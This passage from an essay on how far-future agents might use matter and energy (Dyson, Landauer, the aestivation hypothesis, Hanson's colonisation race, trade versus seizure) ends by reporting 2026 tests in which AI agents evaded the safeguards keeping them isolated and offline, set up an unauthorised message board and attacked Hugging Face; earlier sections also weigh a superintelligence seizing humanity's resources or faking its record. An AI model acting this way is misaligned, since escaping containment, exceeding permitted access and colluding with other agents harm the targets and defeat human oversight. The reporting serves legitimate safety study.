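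### Dyson's slow thinkers

The idea that a colder universe is a better place to think goes back to *Time without end*, in which the physicist Dyson (1979) asked whether life could last forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure rather than on any particular material, so life could move into bodies suited to the cold. He also assumed a scaling law, under which a copy of a living creature that worked at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed.

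Each thought still produces the same amount of entropy, but getting rid of that entropy at half the temperature takes half the energy. Since the creature also thinks half as fast, its power use falls to a quarter. By Dyson's figures, a person at 300 kelvin (K), where 0 K is absolute zero, uses about 200 watts and has one moment of consciousness a second. A copy at 3 K would need 100 seconds for each moment but would use 0.02 watts, so each moment would take 2 joules instead of 200.

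Cooling alone isn't enough, because the creature also has to radiate its waste heat. The heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so below some temperature it can't keep up. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature thinks for a while and then sleeps while its radiator goes on shedding heat. In his example, the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall as *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. This gives

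experience per year ∝ *t*^(−3/4), which adds up to an infinite total, and

energy per year ∝ *t*^(−9/8), which adds up to a finite one.

Dyson calculated that a society as complex as today's humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun gives out in eight hours. The table uses his formulas and his round figure of 10 billion years for the present age of the universe.

| Age of the universe, compared with today | Experience from now on, in years at our speed | Share of the energy left |
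|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 40 billion | 71% |
| 10,000 times | 360 billion | 32% |
| 100 million times | 4 trillion | 10% |

The plan needs a universe that keeps cooling towards absolute zero. In 1998 astronomers found evidence that cosmic expansion is accelerating, and Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, worked out what this would mean for Dyson's creatures. If dark energy keeps a constant density, space will always contain very faint radiation at a fixed temperature. Nothing can stay colder than that without a refrigerator, which uses energy. Every thought therefore uses at least a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. The radiation cannot serve as fuel, because cooling an object enough for the radiation to warm it takes more energy than the warming gives back.

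Krauss and Starkman think that hibernation would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. Hibernating beings need an alarm clock, and every clock eventually breaks, with nobody awake to repair it. A mind with a finite memory also has to erase old thoughts to make room for new ones, and erasing produces heat. They add that the end could be 10⁵⁰ years away or more.

These arguments rule out thinking forever. An agent that wants to compute as much as possible can accept a finite total, but it has to decide when to use its energy.

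### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found the least energy that it takes to erase a bit. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Since two different pasts now lead to the same present, the lost difference has to turn up somewhere else as entropy. If it goes into surroundings at temperature *T*, the energy needed is at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The coldest surroundings freely available today are the cosmic background radiation, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, at 2.7 K. In the far future they will be the fixed radiation that defeated Dyson's plan, which Sandberg and colleagues put at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K.

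| Surroundings | Temperature | Least energy per erased bit | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Background radiation today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.9 × 10²² |
| The far-future floor | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

Most steps in a calculation needn't erase any information. A computer can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to its starting state, which in principle takes no energy. But it can't avoid errors forever, and correcting an error erases the information about whether the bit was wrong. So even a computer that erases as little as possible eventually uses up its energy.

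### Sleeping until the universe is cold

The last figure in the table is 10³⁰ times the one above it, which is the gain that Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković claimed for waiting. They called their idea the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. It offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, namely that aliens arose early, took the resources they wanted and are now dormant.

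The background radiation cools as space expands, and its temperature will halve about every 12 billion years. A 10³⁰-fold gain in computing per unit of energy takes 100 halvings, or 1.2 trillion years (Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion). They calculate that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, would power more computing than the whole observable universe would if converted today.

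They make two fairly mild assumptions about goals. The first is that nearly any goal benefits from more resources, and the second is that the amount of information an agent can process and store is a good measure of how far it can serve its goal. They admit that the scenario would not hold if an agent could turn energy directly into something it values without computing.

The security assumption is more demanding. The sleepers must hold their territory against both newcomers inside it and equally powerful civilisations at its edge, so they would leave automatic guards behind. They must also stay coordinated, because one impatient faction could wake early and use up the stored resources. Sandberg and colleagues therefore treat each civilisation as something close to a singleton, with very good though not perfect control over its own members. Their explanation for the empty sky also assumes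 that some civilisations are much older than ours and able to spread widely, that at least some of these choose to sleep, and that sleeping leaves few traces.

Waiting also requires extreme patience and safety. A gain of 10³⁰ over 1.2 trillion years is a growth rate of only about six parts in 100 billion a year, and the agent's discount rate and yearly risk of loss together have to stay below that. Even a perfectly patient agent should compute at once if its yearly chance of losing the store is above one in 17 billion. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a system which slowly keeps adding backup copies has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

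### How much of the gain is within reach

The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit. Computers heat up as they run, so a computer would have to run extremely slowly to stay near the temperature of a cold sky. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a spherical computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of about 160 million light years. Even running on a single watt, it would settle at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, ten billion billion times warmer than the universe's minimum temperature.

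For a fixed store of energy, the number of erasures grows only as the fourth root of the time taken to use it up. Using the energy ten thousand times more slowly therefore gives ten times as much computing. The table applies this relation to the energy from converting all the ordinary matter in a supercluster.

| Working temperature | How long the store lasts | Erasures | Gain over erasing at 2.7 K |
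|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 2 × 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | around 10¹³⁰ years | 7 × 10¹¹⁴ | 10³⁰ |

Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ erasures for the first row, but this looks like a slip, because their stated power and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰. That row is for an agent that must finish computing before its matter falls apart, which would happen if protons decay after about 10³³ years. The researchers regard the second row as more realistic than the third, because below roughly 10⁻⁸ K quantum effects cause errors that further cooling doesn't prevent. Near the temperature floor, the computer would take about 100 quadrillion years to lose the heat from erasing a single bit.

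An agent with 10³³ years available would still benefit from sleeping for a trillion years to get a gain of 360,000. But that gain is far smaller than the headline figure, and most of it comes from working slowly.

### Somewhere else to put the waste

In all these calculations, the agent sends its waste entropy into the sky. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that an agent has plenty of other places to put it. Charles Bennett helped found the physics of computation, Robin Hanson is an economist and Jess Riedel is a physicist.

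Sandberg and colleagues hadn't given a full model, so Bennett and colleagues built one for them. It has a memory that fills up with errors, a machine that erases them, a sky whose temperature falls on a fixed schedule, and a store that can supply energy but can't absorb entropy. In this model all the entropy has to go into the sky, so Landauer's formula applies with the sky's temperature, and waiting lets the same energy do more computing, as the sleepers hope. But most of the matter in the universe isn't like the store, which resembles a battery with almost no internal disorder and no room for any.

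They say the resource an agent uses up when it erases a bit is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the most it could have with the same energy. For example, a computer with a million blank bits of spare memory can clear a million errors from its working memory by swapping each error for a blank bit, whatever the temperature of the sky.

Differences in temperature can do the same job. Suppose an agent has two insulated tanks, each with a litre of water, one at 80 °C (353 K) and the other at 20 °C (293 K). As heat flows from the hot tank to the cool one, an engine between them can drive a bit-eraser that pumps the entropy of the errors into the cool tank. The engine stops when both tanks reach 50 °C (323 K). Each litre takes 4,186 joules to warm by one degree, so the total entropy of the water has risen by

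Δ*S* = 4,186 × ln(323² / (353 × 293)) ≈ 36 joules per kelvin.

Dividing by *k* ln 2 gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ erased bits. This number depends on the temperatures of the tanks but not on that of the sky, so the agent can erase as many bits today as in a trillion years. If the insulation leaks, waiting reduces the number.

Today's universe is full of such differences, for example between hot stars and cold gas. Sandberg and colleagues mentioned that ordered systems could take the place of energy, but they assumed that making one would take work unless an agent found it "naturally untapped". Bennett and colleagues reply that the agent is surrounded by untapped ordered systems.

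Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly. He and his co-authors also helped with the model by email, though Bennett and colleagues warn readers not to take this as an endorsement.

### What a colder sky still offers

Once both tanks are at 50 °C, the only difference left to exploit is the one between the water and the sky. For a store at temperature *T*ₛ that takes *C* joules to warm by one degree, the greatest number of erasures is

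*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*T*ₛ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ₛ/*T*))

where *T* is now the temperature of the sky. For the two litres of water, this comes to about 10²⁹ with today's sky and 10⁵⁹ with the sky at its floor. (The formula treats *C* as constant, which isn't true of ice near absolute zero, but the proportion is what counts here.) So the factor of 10³⁰ comes back.

An agent can't collect this gain gradually as the sky cools. If it uses up the whole temperature difference now, the water ends at the sky's temperature, and each small drop in the sky's temperature after that yields erasures in proportion to the square of the drop. Dividing the same fall into twice as many steps gives a quarter as many erasures per step and half as many in total. An agent gets the full gain only if it waits until the end and runs its engine once, and if it never waits, it gets almost nothing after its first round.

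Bennett and colleagues therefore accept that an agent would eventually have a reason to wait, but only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. Until then, it can compute without giving up any later reward. For example, evening out the tanks' temperatures doesn't change how much heat they hold, so the agent can make its 3.8 × 10²⁴ erasures now and still have the same warm water to use when the sky is colder. It loses the later reward only if it lets its waste escape into the sky too early, which Bennett and colleagues compare to eating seed corn.

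Even an agent whose own matter has all reached one temperature needn't wait if it can get more matter. It could build a large insulated box and trap some of the background radiation inside. The box would then be a second store, colder than the first, and the agent could run its engine between the two without letting any entropy escape. It could repeat this until it ran out of matter for boxes. The cooling sky therefore gives the agent an extra reason to take over as much of the universe as possible, including cold, lifeless matter that would otherwise be worthless to it.

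This reply defeats the argument for staying idle, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that most of the computing would come late. With the two tanks, the agent can erase about 10²⁴ bits early without reducing the number it can erase later, but that later number is 10⁵⁹ if the ideal formula holds down to the lowest temperatures. Bennett and colleagues aren't sure that it does. They left out the limits of insulation, the size of atoms and the thinning of the background radiation, which absorbs heat ever more slowly as it thins. They say it is unclear whether any reason to wait would remain in a more realistic model.

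They also point out that this reasoning applies beyond computing. Any goal that involves moving matter against friction, such as a galaxy-scale art project, uses up negentropy in the same way. A paperclip maximiser would face the same choice about the energy it needs to bend wire.

The second part of the reply concerns speed. Hanson explains in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that the negentropy a computer uses for each step is roughly inversely proportional to the time it allows for that step. An agent with a fixed amount of computing to do in 1,000 years would use about twice as much negentropy per step if it slept through the first 500, so it has a reason to start early. This matters when the deadline is close, but an agent with 10³³ years ahead of it would lose only one part in 10²¹ of its time by sleeping for a trillion years, so the extra negentropy used would be negligible.

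### What an agent loses while it waits

An agent that plans to wait for a colder universe still has reason to gather matter first, because matter left where it is can be lost. The biggest loss comes from cosmic expansion, which will cut our Local Group off from all other galaxies in about an eighth of the time the sky takes to reach its lowest temperature. If the agent waited until then to start gathering, almost all the matter would be out of reach.

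Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the stars in a supercluster weigh 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms. With probes at half the speed of light, an agent could reach about 1,900 times as much, and at 99 per cent of light speed about 69,000 times as much. These factors are far smaller than the 10³⁰ gain from waiting, and Sandberg and colleagues note that some agents may be content to stay at home and wait. But an agent that wants as much computing as possible can have both gains, since they multiply. Planning to wait doesn't change whether a probe is worth launching, because waiting would raise the value of the energy in the probe and of the matter it brings in by the same factor.

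Whether the agent should also bring the matter home depends on its goal. If computing counts wherever it happens, each outpost can store and use its own supply. If the results have to come together in one place, the agent has to move galaxies, using part of each one as fuel. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that 7.7 per cent of all the reachable mass could arrive this way, or about 2,700 times what the home supercluster holds. If thin gas and dark matter can't serve as fuel, the amount that arrives is about a hundred times smaller.

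Stars also lose mass as they burn. A typical star radiates away about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime, which Sandberg and colleagues consider too little to worry about. This is right only for an agent that can turn any kind of matter into energy, for example by using black holes. They expect the share of hydrogen to fall to about 20 per cent within a trillion years, from around 70 per cent in the Sun today, so an agent that depended on fusing hydrogen would lose most of its fuel.

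They go through several smaller losses:

- About 2.5 per cent of the matter that forms stars ends up in black holes. An agent could prevent this by scattering dust in gas clouds, so that they break up into smaller stars.
- Gas escapes from galaxies. The most extravagant remedy is a graphene balloon around the whole galaxy, which would weigh as much as 1.8 million Suns and save only about ten times its own weight in gas.
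- Colliding galaxies throw out stars and gas. Steering one galaxy clear would use up practically all of its ordinary matter, so it makes sense only for an agent that can use dark matter too.

### What each side expects us to see

The hypothesis holds only if these losses are small enough to ignore, because efforts to prevent them would be visible. In an online discussion of the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, one reader objected that a small fraction of an astronomical supply is still astronomical, so the sleepers should be out collecting it. The reader added that if the loss is trivial enough for the sleepers to let the stars burn, they have little reason to stop an impatient neighbour from building collectors around those stars. They might still stop a neighbour that planned to use up the stars rather than just collect their light.

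Some arithmetic supports the first objection. The Sun's lifetime output of light is equivalent to about 1.35 × 10²⁷ kilograms of matter. The mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan weigh 1.7 × 10²³ kilograms and would make a third of this energy usable. If the agent could store the energy and keep the mirrors working, it would save the equivalent of about 2,700 times their mass. An agent that wanted as much computing as possible would be unlikely to forgo that energy. Leaving the stars alone suits an agent whose goal gains little from extra resources, but such an agent also has less reason to wait for a colder universe.

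Sandberg and colleagues make predictions that astronomers could test. Where sleepers are protecting their matter and energy, less matter than expected should escape from galaxies, and some galaxy clusters might be heavier than standard cosmology allows. A sleeper that wanted to keep as much mass and energy as possible in one connected region would be moving whole galaxies, with engines brighter than the galaxies themselves. Nobody has seen this, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers near us either care only about their own neighbourhood or don't mind losing contact with their outposts.

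If Bennett and colleagues are right, old civilisations have no reason to be asleep, and a quiet sky needs some other explanation. Hanson adds that even sleeping civilisations would have to stay quite active to watch for attacks. But an active civilisation wouldn't necessarily be bright, since one that kept its waste entropy in its own stores, as the reply recommends, would radiate very little. It would also have a strong motive to put out or enclose the stars, because a star radiating at thousands of degrees into a sky at 2.7 K destroys a temperature difference that nobody can restore. On this view, an active civilisation would show up as a region where the stars had gone dark.

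## Several agents competing for the same matter

Two agents own equal stocks of capital, meaning machines, energy and anything else that can produce more, and both stocks earn 5 per cent a year. The first agent uses 4 per cent of its stock each year for what it values, such as making paperclips, and the second uses 1 per cent. After 500 years the second agent has about 3 million times as much capital as the first, because it left more of its stock invested. It took nothing from the first agent and need not have wanted to own more.

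If there is only one agent, we can predict much of what will happen to the matter around it from its goal. With several agents, we also need to know which of them will end up with the matter, because a few agents with unusual habits could come to own nearly all of it. The outcome depends on whether owners can keep what they have and on who gets the matter that nobody owns yet.

### If holdings are secure

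After the agents use their shares, the saver's stock grows at 4 per cent a year and the spender's at 1 per cent. With continuous growth, the saver's stock after *t* years, divided by the spender's, is

e^(0.04*t*) / e^(0.01*t*) = e^(0.03*t*)

which comes to e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, after 500 years.

| Years | Spender's stock | Saver's stock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 46 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 4 |
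| 100 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 |
| 500 | 148 | 485 million | 3.3 million |

The saver makes fewer paperclips a year than the spender for only the first 46 years. After that, 1 per cent of its stock is more than 4 per cent of the spender's, so it makes more paperclips each year as well as owning more. Even if the saver began with a millionth of the spender's stock, it would catch up in about 460 years.

Impatience could explain the difference between the spender and the saver. An agent that values the logarithm of what it uses each year does best by using a fixed share of its stock, equal to its discount rate. The spender would then discount at 4 per cent and the saver at 1 per cent.

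A return of 5 per cent won't last if the best investments run out. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied an economy in which the return falls as the total stock of capital grows. Each household has its own constant discount rate, and in the long run the most patient household owns all the capital. For example, when the return to the two agents has fallen to 3 per cent, the spender's stock shrinks by 1 per cent a year while the saver's still grows by 2 per cent. The saver stops growing only when the return reaches 1 per cent, and by then the spender is losing 3 per cent a year.

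Frank Ramsey, whose theory of saving is the basis for Becker's model, had already guessed that society would divide in this way. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove a strong version for an economy whose households can't borrow. The most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

Besides secure property, the result requires every household to last for ever, keep its discount rate constant and earn the same return as the others. Bouché and Pakhnin find in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that if new agents keep arriving with nothing, less patient agents can keep some capital too, though in some cases the most patient still own it all. The return also has to fall. If it stays constant, the economist Hayashi explains, households split into those whose wealth dwindles and those whose wealth grows without limit. Both agents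 in the example discount at less than 5 per cent, so the wealth of both would grow for ever, but the spender's share of the total would still shrink towards zero.

This is a different route to convergence from the one Omohundro and Bostrom described. Even if most agents had no interest in gathering matter on a vast scale, the few that reinvested the most would come to hold most of it. But the process selects for patient agents whatever their final goals, so the winner could be one that wants paperclips or one that wants cathedrals. The process also favours agents that never use anything. An agent that reinvested its whole 5 per cent would be 148 times richer than the saver after 500 years, but it would have used none of that wealth for its final goal.

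Once every reachable star has an owner, a patient agent can expand only by buying from others. An impatient owner that values paperclips may be willing to sell, because it would rather have a few more of them now than a galaxy in a billion years.

### If matter belongs to whoever arrives first

An agent can wait to use matter it has already stored, but if it waits to claim a star, another agent may take it first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) assumes that the first colonist to reach an empty star gets it, because property rights seem very hard to enforce against craft that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson then works out what kind of colonist would live at the edge of a wave of settlement that had spread for a very long time.

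Space in his model is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, and its colony grows for *s* years before launching *N* seeds of its own. Each flies a distance *x* at speed *v*, and *A* seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey. Leaving out the time a seed takes to stop, the colonists advance at an average speed of

*w* = *x* / (*s* + *x*/*v*)

and they can keep this up only if *N*/*A* is at least 1.

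Suppose each colony at the edge could leave two successors. Some colonies could then give up part of that growth for speed, by launching sooner or aiming further, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. This continues until no lineage can go faster without dying out. At that point, on average only one of the seeds an oasis launches survives to settle another oasis.

In an invented example that illustrates the fastest strategy, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and a tenth of them survive each 10 light years. A colony grows quickly once established, then slows as it uses up the best material.

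| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Longest jump that one seed survives, in light years | Years in flight | Average speed, as share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 40 | 80 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.17 |

The colonists who stay for 100 years win. This fits Hanson's finding that, if seeds fail at a constant rate per light year, colonists at the edge don't launch new ones until their local growth has begun to slow.

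Some colonists might also want paperclips. If each of their colonies puts 90 per cent of its resources into making them, it can launch only 1,000 seeds after 100 years, which reduces the colonists' average speed from 0.22 to 0.19 of the speed of light. After a million years, they are about 35,000 light years behind the edge. If they put only 1 per cent into paperclips, they are still about 135 light years behind. That is more than three jumps, so colonists who make no paperclips have already taken the best oases around them.

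Seeds at the edge also have to be sturdy. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, hardening the seeds enough to halve their rate of loss raises that to one in a million. A colony would then do as well with a million hardened seeds as with a trillion plain ones.

Hanson's colonists don't discount a return, however late it comes, as long as it keeps up with the moving frontier. They value it less if it falls behind. They might invest for thousands of years in a faster engine, but a mine that produces metal slowly is of little use to them, because the frontier will have moved on by the time the metal is ready.

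### What the race leaves behind

Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth at an oasis and then leave. They may leave most of a star's light or mass unused, because projects that large take too long to yield benefits. Anyone left behind wants to catch up with the frontier as soon as possible. This rivalry therefore makes agents spread as fast as they can but take less from each place than a lone paperclip maximiser would.

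Matter left behind by the first wave of colonists could attract others. Hanson thinks the most serious gap in his analysis may be that he says little about slower waves with different preferences. A slow paperclip maker following the first wave could find plenty of iron, but if it travelled at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half as much volume.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a later, non-mathematical version of the model, considers colonists who leave a few settlers at the oases they pass through. The race selects only weakly against leaving settlers, and a few would be enough to turn a dead region into a busy one. Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading it, so the first settlers could hold it indefinitely. Even in this model, then, the eventual use of most of the matter would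 depend on which settlers the frontier colonists happened to leave behind rather than on the race, and Hanson says those settlers' habits could be fairly arbitrary.

Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. The race he describes depends on selection over many generations of colonists whose goals vary and whose descendants mostly inherit them. With jumps of 40 light years, crossing the Milky Way takes about 2,500 generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes fly directly to other galaxies and copy themselves only two or three times, so selection would have almost no opportunity to change their goals. Hanson's assumptions exclude such long flights.

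A strong central government could also prevent the race by ensuring that all colonists had nearly the same goals. It would have to act early. While the home economy is still growing fast, later and better-equipped expeditions can overtake anyone who breaks the rules, but once growth slows, they can never catch fast colonists.

### Unclaimed matter

Patient agents win in Becker's economy and fast ones win on Hanson's frontier mainly because the two models differ in one assumption about property. If an agent could claim a distant star from home and everyone respected the claim, it would have no reason to hurry, and could invest in better engines for a thousand years before collecting the star. If a claim counts only once someone has landed, an agent that waits may lose the star to a faster one.

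In both models, agents keep what they already occupy, so selection for speed could be followed by selection for patience. The fastest agent would get each star first, but who still owned it a million years later would depend on patience. The second stage requires that owners can trade, which would be slow and awkward between distant stars.

People also disagree about whether distant colonies would leave one another alone. Drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, Phil Torres argues in *Nautilus* that colonising space could make human extinction more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed. If Torres is right, neither model is secure enough, because agents would also have to worry about losing the stars they had settled.

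### Arriving late

Bostrom's main argument is about an agent with no rivals, but he adds that an agent that starts late may have nowhere left to colonise if competitors have already secured the accessible resources. It might want matter as much as any other agent, but sending probes would gain it nothing. Someone who saw that it sent none could easily conclude that its goal was modest.

How late an agent can start and still compete for distant matter depends on the speed of its probes. Suppose one agent launches its probes at 80 per cent of light speed, and a rival on the same planet launches a century later at 81 per cent. The rival's probes overtake the others after about 6,500 light years and reach everything beyond that point first. If both travelled at the same speed, the rival would never catch up. Since the reachable universe extends for billions of light years, a slight advantage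 in speed matters far more than a century's head start.

A lone paperclip maximiser loses almost nothing by spending a thousand years on better engines. An agent with a rival has to weigh the better engines against what the rival might do in the meantime, such as destroy the agent's launchers. Whichever agent starts first may be best placed to destroy the other's launchers, so the greatest danger for a latecomer may be that it never gets to launch. Bostrom says that an agent unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic problems that nobody yet fully understands, and that these may be important exceptions to the usual arguments for convergence.

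### Trade or seizure

A latecomer can still try to buy matter from its owners or take it by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that an agent will trade only while it gains more from trade than from force. In their example, an agent could gain far more by covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories than by trading with people. It would build the laboratories if people couldn't stop it and it placed no value on the region where they live.

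We can write the choice as an inequality. Suppose a neighbour's matter yields *Y* a year to whoever controls it, and that trading with the neighbour gives the agent *b* a year. An attack uses up resources worth *W* and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the trade ends too. With a discount rate of *ρ*, the agent does better to attack if

(*pY* − *b*) / *ρ* > *W*

Let *Y* be 50, *b* be 20, *W* be 300 and *p* be one half. An agent that discounts at 5 per cent expects to gain 100 from attacking and lose 300, so it trades. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the expected gain rises to 500, so the agent attacks. If the chance of success were 0.3, the agent would trade at either rate, because *pY* would be 15, which is less than *b*.

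Selection for patience doesn't necessarily produce peaceful owners. A conquest brings large losses at first and gains for ever after, and a patient agent gives more weight to those later gains. Patience favours peace when an attack would start a long feud, because a patient agent also gives more weight to later losses. Which effect applies depends on whether the victim can retaliate after the attack, and so on the two sides' relative strength.

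Benson-Tilsen and Soares model rivals as part of how a region responds, so their model offers little insight into agents competing for the same matter. They leave the harder case of two similarly strong agents, each trying to predict the other, for future work.

Agents might avoid fighting by making promises that others can check. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. It could then make deals that nobody would otherwise trust it to honour. Bostrom warns that an agent without this goal, which cooperates only because doing so helps it make more paperclips, would change its behaviour at once if it ever expected to do better by destroying its partners.

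### Cooperation as a convergent goal

Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite two writers who think agents would cooperate for much the same reason that they would gather resources. Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade. Waser argued in 2008 that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", because collaboration and trade help with so many goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that these arguments hold only while dealing with people is the easiest way to get their resources, which would stop being true if a machine became much stronger than all of humanity.

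Cooperation helps agents that face rivals, and it could emerge from Hanson's race. He suggests that related colonists might form "threads" whose members avoid sending seeds to the same oasis and work together to keep outsiders away. Threads that cooperated well would gradually take over more of the frontier. But they would cooperate to get more matter than their neighbours, and the race would not lead them to help anyone who had nothing to offer. If cooperation is convergent only in this sense, it doesn't protect the weak, although Waser's word "ethics" suggests it would.

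A more recent argument does apply to weak agents. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* claims that even a superintelligence with the wrong goals could have reason to preserve humanity if it thought it might later encounter other observers, such as aliens, their machines, or anyone running the world as a simulation. An alien civilisation might, for example, be more willing to deal with a machine that had spared its makers.

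The machine would not need to think this very likely. Leaving the Earth its sunlight takes less than a billionth of the Sun's output. If a good reputation would one day be worth a thousandth of the Sun's output, a chance of about one in two million that it mattered would be enough to justify leaving the Earth its light. But the machine would also have to consider observers who preferred the opposite or didn't care, and it might be able to fake its record. It could satisfy a fairly undemanding observer by keeping a few thousand people in a reserve. Bostrom, who also mentions simulators, says only that a machine's reasons would depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in.

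*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) argues that seeking power doesn't help with every goal, especially not stability, and that it is convergent only in specific contexts and under specific pressures. Rivals seem to be one such pressure. An agent that wanted only stability would have little reason to expand if it were alone, but might need to match a neighbour that was expanding towards it.

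*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an agent obsessed with a single goal would be confined to a very small niche, while one with many values is more robust because each value keeps the others from going to extremes. If so, single-minded agents might lose the competition. On Hanson's frontier, by contrast, the colonists who succeed sacrifice everything to speed. The disagreement may arise because *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* assumes an open-ended and unpredictable world, while Hanson's colonists have had the same technology for ages and know what kind of oasis lies ahead. An agent can also pursue one final goal by flexible means. A paperclip maximiser that studied biology, trade and war in order to make more paperclips would not be confined to a small niche.

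Whether an AI system cooperates may depend on how people train it. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of training agents as if the world were a fixed source of feedback. Once the agents are deployed, people and other machines respond to them, and the world no longer matches the one they trained in. Trivedi and colleagues therefore doubt that a superintelligence built this way would cooperate, which counts against the idea that cooperation comes automatically with intelligence.

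*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, which defends a view like Waser's, accepts that experiments would count against the view if they showed artificial systems defecting more as they became more intelligent. Such experiments would be a useful test of how systems behave towards their equals, but would reveal less about how a system treats those who can't retaliate, unless they included much weaker partners.

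### Storage that others can steal

A saver can keep its advantage over a spender despite theft. If thieves take 2 per cent a year from both, both growth rates fall by the same amount, so the saver still gets ahead at the same rate. But if thieves target the bigger stock, taking 4 per cent a year from the saver and nothing from the spender, the saver's stock stops growing, and after 500 years the spender is 148 times richer.

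For an agent that stores its resources, the risk of theft works like extra impatience. With rivals, that risk depends partly on what each expects the others to do. Suppose two agents share an unguarded store of 100 units, and each unit will be *m* times as useful if they leave it for a century. If both wait, each gets 50*m*. If both take what they can now, each gets 50. If only one takes now, it gets all 100 and the other gets nothing. An agent that thinks the other will wait with probability *q* should wait itself if

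50*mq* > 100*q* + 50(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1 / (*m* − 1)

If the units triple in usefulness, each agent should wait only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to wait. If their usefulness only doubles, neither agent can gain by waiting, although both would be better off if both waited than if both took the units now. Two agents that each preferred to wait could therefore still use up the store immediately because neither trusted the other.

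If waiting for a colder universe multiplied the value of stored resources by 10³⁰, even a tiny chance that the other agent would also wait would justify waiting. But the other agent would have to wait for over a trillion years, so even a tiny chance each year that it stops waiting could cancel the gain.

An agent can guard a store more easily if, as Hanson assumes, defence takes fewer resources than attack. Hanson adds that long-distance weapons might still destroy an oasis that nobody had the resources to capture. A large store might then be safer hidden or divided among several places, even if that made it less productive.

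Using resources early protects an agent from theft only if a rival can't undo the result. A rival can't steal a calculation that has already been done, so an agent that values computing for its own sake has a reason to use its resources sooner when it fears theft. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist at the end of time gets no such protection, because a rival can melt down finished paperclips as easily as it can steal the wire.

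## AI agents that gathered computing power and access, 2024 to 2026

The agents in the earlier cases are imaginary. Real AI agents are much weaker, and nobody can state their final goals with confidence, but some have taken resources that nobody gave them. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

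*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to achieve. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote out.

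### A task that many agents couldn't do

Each agent was a separately running copy of a language model that could run commands on a computer. OpenAI gave the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. An agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other way of getting it. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough access.

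OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 got past the safeguards meant to keep them apart and off the open internet, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents communicated on a message board they had set up without permission. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

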